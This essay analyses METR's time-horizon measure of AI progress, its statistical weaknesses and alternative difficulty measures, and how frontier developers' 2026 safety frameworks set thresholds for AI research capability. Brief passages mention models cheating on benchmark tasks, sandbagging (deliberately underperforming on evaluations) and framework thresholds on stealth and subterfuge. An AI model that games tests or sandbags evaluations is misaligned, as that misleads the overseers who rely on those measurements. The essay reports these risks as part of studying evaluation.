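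*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports METR's results from a new task set. The update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times and some more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Models remain weaker on tasks that depend on judgment.

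In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Going from one hour to a 40-hour working week in 20 months takes 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. This is close to the reported rate, even though the two horizons come from different task sets. Growth has been faster than the long-run trend, which Kwa puts at one doubling every six to seven months.

### How precise the horizons are

METR treats each human time as exact, but people's completion times vary a lot. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor of 3 to about 1.65. But the longest tasks tend to have estimates instead of timings, and their true lengths are probably shorter than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated.

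*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. The table combines these results with Barry's.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times as long or as short | ErnestScribbler |
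| Taking account of failed human attempts | 28–47% longer | ErnestScribbler |
| Correcting for noise in human times | About 30% shorter for the best models, with 0–60% plausible | Barry |
| Other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% shorter for recent models | Barry |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models | Barry |

The error in the first row is hypothetical. It would apply if, for instance, METR's engineers were all unusually slow. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Random noise that averages out matters less, and including it widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

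The doubling time depends on ratios, so overstating every human time by the same factor would not change it. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the interval between doublings would stay the same. The trend would change only if the proportional error varied with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which the public data cannot rule out. Long tasks would then look shorter than they should relative to short ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart indicates.

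With a logistic curve, a model's 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AIs occasionally fail them, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower. When Barry altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

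Horizons at higher reliability levels are even harder to estimate. Kwa thinks estimating a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with well under 1% of them flawed. If the tests for 2% of tasks in each range were broken, even a perfect AI could not reach 99%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro found a much higher share of broken tasks than 2%.

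### What a tenfold rise means

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f that can only stay level or rise:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each AI has its own α, but all share the same β and f. A second model also gives every task its own latent difficulty, as in the Rasch model. This difficulty is the value of f for the task's human time, plus one deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself. The second model also allows for the fact that repeated runs by one AI on one task tend to have the same outcome. If runs were independent, about 60% of these sets would be expected to be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

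The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's data, then, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

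Suppose an AI completes 50% of 2-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is 2 minutes. If its successor's success rate is 5 percentage points higher on both, the new horizon is 30 minutes, fifteen times as long, though a user might not notice the improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian distinguish predictiveness from comparability. Predictiveness is how well human time predicts which tasks an AI will complete. Comparability is whether human time relates to difficulty in the same way all along the scale, so that equal rises in horizon mean equal gains. On METR's tasks, predictiveness is strong overall but weak between 2 and 30 minutes, and this local weakness damages comparability. Conversely, a scale on which every doubling of human time added the same tiny amount of difficulty would be perfectly comparable but almost useless for prediction.

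To check that the curve was not just fitting noise, they divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both new models predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. The gain is modest and comes largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual AIs, the uncertainty is too large to say that the new models predict better, and for the strongest AIs the curves nearly coincide. The flat region therefore mainly corrects the chart for older AIs and does not explain away the recent growth.

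Nguyen and Fithian's oddest finding is that their α values, which measure each AI's ability without reference to human time, match METR's published horizons almost exactly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). The horizons from their own improved model match METR's less closely. METR's straight line averages over the whole task set, so it smooths out the flat region. The published horizons may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks but a less accurate estimate of the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, which is how METR defines them.

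The near-straight relation between difficulty and human time may not continue beyond a day for the new, longer tasks. Another flat stretch, say between 30 and 100 hours, would make time horizons rise sharply with little real improvement, and a steep one would make progress appear to stall. Neither pattern would be visible in a straight-line fit, so METR would need to plot difficulty against human time for the new tasks.

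### Inferring human time from agents' results

Timing experts is slow and expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to run the calculation backwards, from AIs' results to human times. They pooled results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks and fitted a two-parameter version of the Rasch model:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

As before, θ is the AI's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The extra parameter a measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. For the 170 METR tasks in the data, a straight line fitted between b and the logarithm of human time explains 81% of the variance. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. The line also gives a predicted human time for any other task with an estimated b.

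The predictions were checked on Cybench, a set of security competition problems with records of how fast the first human team solved each one. Of the predicted times, 92.3% were between half and twice the recorded time. Two language models that estimated the times from the task descriptions got the order of the tasks right but consistently overestimated how long they took. On SWE-bench Verified, which has only rough time bands, the median predicted time rose from each band to the next.

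The Cybench result excludes every problem that no AI solved, presumably including many of the longest. Even for the remaining problems, the predictions explain only 45% of the variance in human times. Liu and colleagues also describe their six-month doubling time as an independent reproduction of METR's trend. The AI results on the other benchmarks are new evidence, but the conversion to hours relies on METR's human times, so any systematic error in those times also affects BRIDGE's estimates.

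A more basic limit is that BRIDGE assumes that difficulty for AIs tracks human time, so it cannot test that assumption. If unfair tests make agents fail a 10-minute bug fix, BRIDGE will assign it a human time of hours. It is useful for expressing a benchmark's difficulty in human time, a familiar unit, where the relation already holds. It cannot grade new work in advance because it needs AIs' results first.

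### Whom METR timed

A task's human completion time depends on who does it. METR recruited skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. The recruits also had no prior knowledge of the codebases. Someone who had maintained the program in the race-condition task for years might immediately suspect the right two processes, and the same task would then take 1 hour instead of 6.

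Kwa's reason for leaving out failed attempts is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But an engineer giving up after 5 hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than 5 hours. Kwa agrees that counting such failures would lengthen the recorded times, and ErnestScribbler's figures suggest an increase of 28–47%. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would also raise average times, by about 25%. Kwa argues that METR made defensible choices and kept to them. That consistency supports comparisons between models more than it supports the accuracy of any single time horizon.

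The deliberately absurdly titled LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's human comparison is also flawed because it holds the success rate at 50% for tasks of every length, while people's own success rates fall as tasks get longer. If experts complete 95% of 10-minute tasks and 50% of 20-hour tasks, an AI with a 10-minute horizon is far behind them on 10-minute tasks, but an AI with a 20-hour horizon matches them on 20-hour tasks. The post concludes that METR's chart understates how quickly AIs are approaching human reliability. It accepts that horizons are sensitive to who was timed, but found that stronger human results delayed the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

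### Whether the tasks resemble real work

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the newsletter Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to support the conclusions people draw from them. Kwa largely agrees that the tasks are unlike real work, since they are self-contained and well defined, while most projects that take people months involve collaboration. Automatic scoring adds another bias, because AI companies can train models on any kind of task that a program can score. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build scored tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own, which Kwa says is hard.

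The blogger shash42 made this point more concretely in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). At the time, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that separated the leading models, and most were security contests or machine-learning problems. A company that trained heavily on those two kinds could raise its horizon considerably by solving one or two more tasks. shash42 does not accuse companies of training for the chart, since they have other reasons to train on such tasks. The longer task set should reduce the weight of any single task, but companies still have an incentive to train on work that can be scored.

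METR can point to a follow-up study that estimated horizons in several other domains and found similar growth. Witkin replies in a comment on Transformer that those benchmarks share the same weaknesses, since many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are no more realistic, and companies tune their models for them too. If so, agreement between the benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems, because one cause could inflate the results on all of them.

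*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, between horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to internal work being messier than METR's tasks.

Some of the gap probably has other causes. Naam derived the METR horizons in the comparison from each model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than measuring them directly. Impossible requests would also greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of real requests at every length are impossible, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, a factor of 33 is larger than any of the errors in the human times. Hong (2026) provides further evidence in *How good are Fable 5.2 and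 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where none of the six models tested on real work from Epoch AI met Epoch's standard for employees. The evidence seems good enough to conclude that METR's horizons overstate the length of ordinary office or research tasks that people can delegate, but too rough to say by how much.

### Whether the scale has equal steps

An AI with a 20-hour time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a 10-hour horizon. Critics go further and argue that benchmark results can only rank AIs. For example, raising the success rate on a task such as making a scientific discovery from 0% to 1% could transform the world, while raising it from 90% to 99% might hardly matter. If the results give only a ranking, questions such as whether progress is accelerating have no answer, because they depend on how one spaces the vertical axis.

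Nguyen and Fithian's curve deals with part of this objection by assuming that equal changes in log-odds, rather than equal ratios of human time, are equal steps. Benchmark data cannot show whether equal changes in log-odds have equal consequences. Kwa similarly concedes that, in practice, doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AIs automate, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to repair.

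The ranking is still useful, as is the literal statement that horizons double every few months, but a forecast that treats the trend as a law goes beyond the data. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models to METR's data. The models fit equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely. Kwa cites a forecasting model of AI progress in which changing a single assumption about how fast horizon growth accelerates moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten, much more than the factor of two that Barry found with other curves.

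### Where human time predicts poorly

Human time can still be a useful measure in a domain where models have short horizons. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. Human time could still rank the visual tasks correctly, but a minute of human work represents very different amounts of difficulty in different domains. A one-minute visual task could be as hard for a model as an hour of programming, so researchers should state the kind of work a horizon covers.

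Human time has a more serious weakness as a measure when it fails to rank tasks within a domain. Nguyen and Fithian cite two such cases. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and in 2026 Mertens and others found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of labour-market tasks. The video result may arise because a long video takes a person a long time to watch, even if the question about it is easy.

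A third case, closer to coding agents, is SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with whether a model succeeded at it. Price should be a decent stand-in for engineers' hours, and Kwa admits to not knowing why it fails here. Price also reflects urgency and what a client is willing to pay, so the result is weaker evidence than a lack of correlation with measured time would be. But the jobs are ordinary commercial software work, and METR's strong correlation may not carry over to such work.

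### Why human time works, and what it hides

On METR's software tasks, human completion time meets several criteria that code measures fail. It predicts AI success in task families that were not used in the fitting, and the relation holds across 26 AIs of very different ability. An expert can estimate it from the task description without a reference patch, though the estimate is often off by a factor of 2 or more.

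Human completion time measures how long the whole task took a person, so it includes work that measuring the patch leaves out, such as investigating the cause of a race condition. An obscure codebase, scattered changes and slow tests each lengthen the time, and nobody has to decide in advance how much weight each deserves. But scattered edits that are mechanical, such as renames, add little time for an expert and little difficulty for an agent.

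Longer tasks may also be harder simply because they give an agent more chances to fail. METR noted in its 2025 post announcing the time horizon that agents struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with single steps. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of making an irrecoverable mistake in each minute's worth of human work, and completes half of all 64-minute tasks. It would complete 71% of 32-minute tasks and 25% of 128-minute ones. The logistic curve with α = 6 and β = 1 gives 73% and 27%. Barry found that a more flexible version of this failure model predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve, so METR's data are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps.

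The comparison with code measures somewhat favors human time. METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, while researchers have mostly tested code measures within a single benchmark, and a wider range makes a correlation stronger. Liu and colleagues' 81% of variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, but in a benchmark with a third as much spread in log human time, the same relation would produce a correlation of only about 0.57. On SWE-bench Verified, where about nine in ten tasks have estimated times below an hour, many tasks probably fall in the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes. Human time may rank those tasks little better than patch size does. None of these studies compares human time and patch size on the same tasks, so it is still unclear how much human time adds once patch size is known.

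Human time also doesn't show what makes a task hard. It measures how people perform, just as a pass rate measures how agents perform, and a correlation between the two doesn't identify the cause of either. Suppose a person needs 6 hours to sort 720 log entries by hand, at 30 seconds each, which is as long as the race-condition task takes. An agent may read all the entries in minutes, and an error in one doesn't affect the others, whereas a wrong theory about the race condition can waste the whole attempt. An evaluator who knew only the human times would predict the same success rate for both tasks, and a developer wouldn't know what to change to make the harder one easier.

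## Unclear requirements and slow feedback

Several things that make a task take a person longer don't show up in the code. A request may be vague, or omit constraints that the person asking takes for granted. There may be no quick way to check the work, and some mistakes can't be undone. Two tasks can differ in all of these ways and still have the same repository and reference patch, so any measure computed from code would be equal for both.

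Slow feedback is part of why the race-condition task takes 6 hours. Suppose the fault appears in one run out of 50. One clean run after a fix is almost no evidence that the fix worked, because a useless patch would also produce a clean run 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of exposing a useless patch, the solver needs 149 runs, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. At a minute per run, checking each theory about the cause takes about two and a half hours. If the fault appeared in every run, the solver could check the same three-line patch in a minute.

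Irreversible mistakes matter because the agent can't try again after making one. An agent that gets a change right 60% of the time, and can see when it has failed and start again, has a 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% chance of succeeding within three independent attempts. If a failed first attempt permanently deletes customers' records, the agent's chance of success stays at 60%.

### METR's messiness score

METR tried to measure such properties in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon. It listed 16 "messiness" factors, ways in which real work might be systematically harder than benchmark tasks. METR marked each factor as present or absent in about a hundred tasks, excluding the very short computer operations, and counted the factors present to score each task from 0 to 16. The left column of this table is not part of METR's list.

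| Kind of difficulty | Factors |
|---|---|
| Unclear requirements | The instructions don't explain the scoring; the solution must work in cases they don't mention; the solver has to seek out information |
| Poor feedback | The task supplies no way to verify the work; the effect of an action is hard to isolate; scoring is not purely automatic |
| Costly mistakes | Some mistakes are irreversible; the environment is hard to reset; a resource is limited; something in the environment exploits weak choices |
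| Changing or unfamiliar conditions | The environment changes by itself; the solver must coordinate in real time; the situation is novel; the task comes from real life |
| Demands on the solver | It has to modify itself; it has to improve itself |

A rater might give the rename task 1 point because it comes from real life. The race-condition task could get 4 points because it also comes from real life, requires the solver to seek out information, has no ready-made check and makes it hard to tell whether a change had any effect. These scores put the two tasks in the right order, and the rater doesn't need a reference patch to assign them.

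METR found that AIs did worse on messier tasks, even after accounting for how long the tasks take humans. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8% lower than human time predicted. Messiness therefore seems to add information beyond human time, and most code measures have not been shown to add as much beyond a line count.

The score is crude, though. It gives needing real-time coordination the same weight as coming from real life, which is the kind of contrived total that Kitchenham and colleagues warned against. It also covers a narrow range. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The relationship might be steeper or flatter at higher scores, but METR had no tasks there to test this. METR could also hardly test the effect of automatic scoring, because programs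 scored almost all of its tasks.

Yes-or-no factors may also be too coarse. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, compared a set of them with AIs' results on METR's tasks and found little relationship. The post suggests that graded ratings might have done better, and that cheating could hide real relationships, because a model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly.

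### Counting ambiguous grammar

The wording of a request is easier to measure than its messiness. Of the 63 features that Al-Haque and Johnson computed for each task, 31 describe the issue text. Some measure its length, the nesting of its clauses and how much neighbouring sentences have in common. Others count three patterns that research on software requirements associates with misreading:

- **Coordination.** In "old files and folders", the folders may or may not have to be old.
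- **Attachment.** In "delete the entry in the log from Monday", either the entry or the log may date from Monday.
- **Reference.** In "the server sends the client its key", the key may belong to either.

The prompt features alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.599, compared with 0.846 for the patch features. Al-Haque and Johnson report that prompt features matter more for tasks of medium difficulty. In 70.3% of those tasks, at least one prompt feature was among the five features that contributed most to the prediction.

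That figure is less impressive than it sounds. After Al-Haque and Johnson removed redundant features, 27 of the remaining 54 described the prompt. Five features drawn at random would include at least one of them 97% of the time:

1 − C(27,5) / C(54,5) = 0.97

The prompt features therefore appear among the leading contributors less often than they would if all features mattered equally.

The features count grammatical patterns, not missing information, so the results don't show that clarity is unimportant. "Fix the broken export" contains no conjunction, prepositional phrase or pronoun, so it scores zero for all three kinds of ambiguity, but it leaves out most of what an agent needs to know. "If a title is in Arabic or Hebrew, the export should write it from right to left" has all three patterns and is clear enough to act on. The data also have little variety, because most of the tasks come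 from SWE-smith, where a language model wrote the issue texts.

### Rewriting the request

A better test is to change what a request contains and keep everything else the same. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) did this in *RealSWE* with tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They first examined 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with an incidental detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark issues contained so little.

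They then selected 381 tasks whose issue texts contained every kind of information in their scheme. Every issue described the problem (for feature requests, the feature wanted) and gave additional details. Bug reports also gave the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug and the software environment, while feature requests also gave the motivation. GPT-5.4 sorted the text into these categories and rewrote it in the casual style of real users. The realistic versions of the tasks kept either the problem alone or the problem and the additional details, in roughly the proportions found among real requests. The repository, the reference patch and the tests stayed the same.

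Seven models attempted each version three times with the scaffold mini-SWE-agent. Their average success rate fell from 52.9% to 43.8% on the 192 bug fixes, and from 40.5% to 36.9% on the 189 feature requests. Every model did worse, and the drop for the strongest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was as large as any other model's. The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second. Because the code was identical in both versions, no measure of code could have predicted these changes.

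Kim, Gwon and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time to find out which kinds mattered. The table gives the average success rate of four models on the bug fixes.

| Version of the bug report | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original issue text | 56% |
| Same information in a casual style | 56% |
| Without the additional details | 54% |
| Also without the environment | 55% |
| Also without the steps to reproduce the bug | 54% |
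| Also without the desired behaviour | 46% |

Nearly all of the loss came from the last step, and that loss was statistically significant for each of the four models. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered the average from 43% to 40%, but the drop was significant for only one model. The drop is probably smaller because a feature request already describes the behaviour the user wants. Style had no consistent effect on either type of request, which fits the weak results for grammatical features.

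The experiment can't separate two possible explanations for the 8-point loss. If the request doesn't state the desired behaviour, an agent may misunderstand what is wrong. Or it may choose a reasonable behaviour that fails the tests, such as returning an empty result for an empty file when the tests require an error message. In the second case the agent's programming is no worse, but the shortened request allows more than one right answer.

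*RealSWE* allows only one message, but a real user would correct a wrong guess in the next one. The results may therefore overstate how much vagueness hurts performance in everyday use. They may also differ for the leading models, which were not tested. The tested models did little to recover the missing information, using on average only about 2% more steps on the realistic versions.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

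There is less evidence about slow feedback, because the slowness makes it expensive to study. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included both tasks that depend on judgement and tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, one judgement task asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

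On coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. An agent speeding up a program can time it after every change and discard whatever doesn't help. When designing an evaluation, though, the agent has no such measurement and must judge for itself whether the design is good. Even an expert may not know until somebody has used it.

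The difference could arise during the attempt or earlier, in training. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, another LessWrong post, gives the standard explanation that reinforcement learning favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. In that case, a model is bad at designing evaluations because it has had little effective practice, and faster feedback during the task might not help much. If the problem is instead a lack of feedback during the attempt, a model should improve as soon as it gets a reliable critic. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent the same tasks with immediate, delayed and no feedback, much as *RealSWE* varied the request. The two judgement tasks can't show which explanation is right, because they differ from coding in subject as well as in feedback.

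Counting useful designs is also a poor way to track progress, because a model whose designs improved from hopeless to nearly useful would still score zero. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score work, so the low results don't show that progress there has stopped.

### Whether progress is slower on messy tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) divided its tasks into those shorter and longer than an hour, then divided each group into a messier and a cleaner half. Success rates were lower in the messier halves, but over successive models they rose at a similar pace to those in the cleaner halves, with no sign of a plateau.

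If that pattern holds for real work, messiness delays progress by a fixed amount of time. For example, if the time horizon on messy work is a quarter of the horizon on clean work, messy work is two doublings behind, or about seven months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Even the 33-fold gap that Naam calculated between METR-based horizons and OpenAI's internal figure would be a lag of only about 18 months.

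But Naam argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's data is closer to the work that matters than METR's comparison, whose "messier" tasks still scored at most 8 out of 16 for messiness. But four months is short, and staff may give an agent messier work as they come to trust it, which would hold the measured horizon down even as the agent improved. The evidence for equal rates of progress is decent for benchmark tasks with a few messy features and weak for anything messier.

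### What benchmarks leave out

Even a deliberate attempt to describe what tasks demand can miss these difficulties if it starts from the patch. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* profiles tasks on three axes, using seven indicators:

- **Spread** combines the entropy of the edits, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the share of the repository's directories that lead to a changed file.
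- **Novelty** is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines.
- **Centrality** covers the fan-in and fan-out of the affected modules, how many recent commits touched the same files, and the size and complexity of the changed functions.

Across 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks and six agents, all seven indicators were associated with success for every agent. The associations were modest, from 0.14 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and the analysis did not adjust for differences between repositories or benchmarks. The entropy of the edits had the strongest association for all six agents, which adds to the evidence that the spread of edits matters. Failures were relatively common in the middle range of novelty, where a patch both adds and deletes code, so difficulty did not simply rise or fall with novelty. The rename task and the race-condition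 task both score 0.5 for novelty because each replaces every line it touches.

The profile shows that benchmarks with the same label contain different work, since every pair of the five differed on at least two axes. But the paper acknowledges that it omits ambiguous requirements, domain knowledge, interactions while the program runs and organisational constraints. Two benchmarks could match on all three axes even if one gave agents far more help. FEA-Bench, for example, gives agents the names and parameters of the functions to write, while FeatBench gives no such hints. On the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, its patches were about as large as the reference patches on FEA-Bench and larger on FeatBench. The hints may have narrowed the model's choices, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

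Automatic tests also limit which unstated constraints a benchmark can enforce. In FeatureBench, another of the five, comments and documentation make up 33.8% of the lines in the reference patches, and Opus 4.6 passed the tests with smaller patches. An agent could leave out all the documentation without lowering its score, although the project's maintainers might reject the change. Human reviewers could check such constraints, but they are slow and expensive, and *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that language models are imperfect replacements.

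Much of what developers ask of agents doesn't lead to a patch. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examined 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents in JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes account for 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro but well under half of the engineers' messages. In the other messages, engineers asked the agent to explain code, answer questions, plan, review, reorganise code or run something. If an engineer asks why a payment service waits three seconds before retrying, a wrong answer may mislead the whole team, but there is no reference patch to measure or test to check the answer.

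## Setting capability thresholds on a complexity scale

A rough measure can be good enough for tracking progress, but near a capability threshold a small error can determine whether a developer has to tighten security or restrict a model's release.

### Building a threshold

Anyone setting a threshold has to choose a harm, a scale, a cut-off, a sample of tasks, a required success rate and a safety margin. Suppose a regulator fears that agents will improve AI systems with so little human help that new models arrive faster than anyone can check them. Testing for this harm directly would mean waiting for it to happen, so the regulator needs a scale that serves as a proxy for the ability that would cause it. The regulator picks patch size, because lines are easy to count, and requires precautions once an agent finishes half of all tasks that involve changing more than 200 lines. Evaluators then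 collect 100 such tasks.

The success rate used to set a threshold should depend on the harm. An attacker whose agent breaks into a system in 5% of attempts, and who can make 100 independent attempts, has a 99% chance of getting in at least once. An agent that replaced a research team would have to be right far more often, or people would spend their time fixing its work. A threshold set at 50% success would therefore come much too late for the break-in and might come too early for the research team. Evaluators also have to define success. MirrorCode, for example, counts a rebuilt program that passes 2,000 of 2,001 tests as a failure.

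Chance also affects scores. An agent with a true success rate of 55% would score below 50% on 100 tasks about 13% of the time, so the rule has to specify how to treat scores close to 50%.

The safety margin allows for growth between one evaluation and the next. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the main ones for this purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow 3.2-fold in six months. A regulator who wanted precautions in place at a horizon of 40 hours would then have to start preparing when a model tests at about 13 hours. If the measured horizons might also be too short by a factor of 2.3, preparation would have to start at about 5.5 hours.

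### When the scale is wrong

The rename task adds 120 lines and deletes 120, so it counts towards the 200-line rule, but it would fall short if the evaluators counted each altered line once. The race-condition task does not count under either method, even though AI research probably needs that kind of debugging more than it needs renaming.

Suppose every task over 200 lines is either a mechanical edit, like the rename, or a new feature that needs design work. The table compares two imaginary agents on two possible samples of 100 tasks.

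| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on mechanical edits | 80% | 90% |
| Success on new features | 5% | 45% |
| Success on short, hard debugging tasks (in neither sample) | 5% | 70% |
| Score on 60 mechanical edits and 40 new features | 50% | 72% |
| Score on 10 mechanical edits and 90 new features | 12.5% | 49.5% |

On the mostly mechanical sample, the rule takes effect for Agent A, which could contribute very little to AI research. On the other sample, it doesn't take effect even for Agent B, which solves most of the hard debugging tasks. The patches could be equally long in both samples, so if a regulator specified only the number of lines, whoever picked the tasks would in effect decide which agents the rule applied to.

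Training can make this worse even if nobody intends to cheat. Long mechanical edits are easy to generate and check automatically, so a developer may train on many of them and raise the agent's score without improving its debugging. An agent that improved only at finding subtle faults would never trigger the rule. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging among the risks that researchers don't yet understand or can't yet evaluate well.

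Line counts can be a poor measure of productivity, as Anthropic's own statistics show. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers contributed 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", even though the company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. In a METR note on the figure, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' output if the new lines were as useful and concise as the old ones. That is a big assumption, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling.

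### What the 2026 frameworks use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds for AI research by comparing models with research staff and looking at how fast AI is improving, rather than in lines, files or hours of human time.

| Developer | Replacing staff | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", within a factor of 5 of the cost | "Double the rate of progress", plausibly because of automated research |
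| OpenAI | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Models could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at similar cost | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

OpenAI's entries give the "Critical" level from its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the lower "High" level, also defined by comparison with staff, when it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal requirements and said that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach.

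Anthropic defines the pace of AI progress as doubled when AI improves as much in one year as it would in two years at the baseline rate. The baseline must be at least the fastest rate Anthropic observed over three or more model generations before AI contributed much to research. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the pace of progress, which also depends on other inputs, such as computing power.

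The thresholds for autonomy contain no numbers. Anthropic's threshold refers to systems with sensitive access and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a separate category for autonomy, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Its current framework has a level for stealth and situational awareness. OpenAI's 2025 framework included autonomous replication only as a research category.

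Benchmarks can provide evidence for these judgements, but no benchmark is itself the threshold. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind may use records of how much AI has accelerated the company's own research, and says that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

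### Why Anthropic stopped using hours

An early version of Anthropic's policy used human time. Anthropic's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" and a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In its October 2024 review of the first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict margins with its techniques.

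In March 2025 Anthropic divided its AI research threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically accelerating AI progress. By February 2026 it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but that reaching that conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy.

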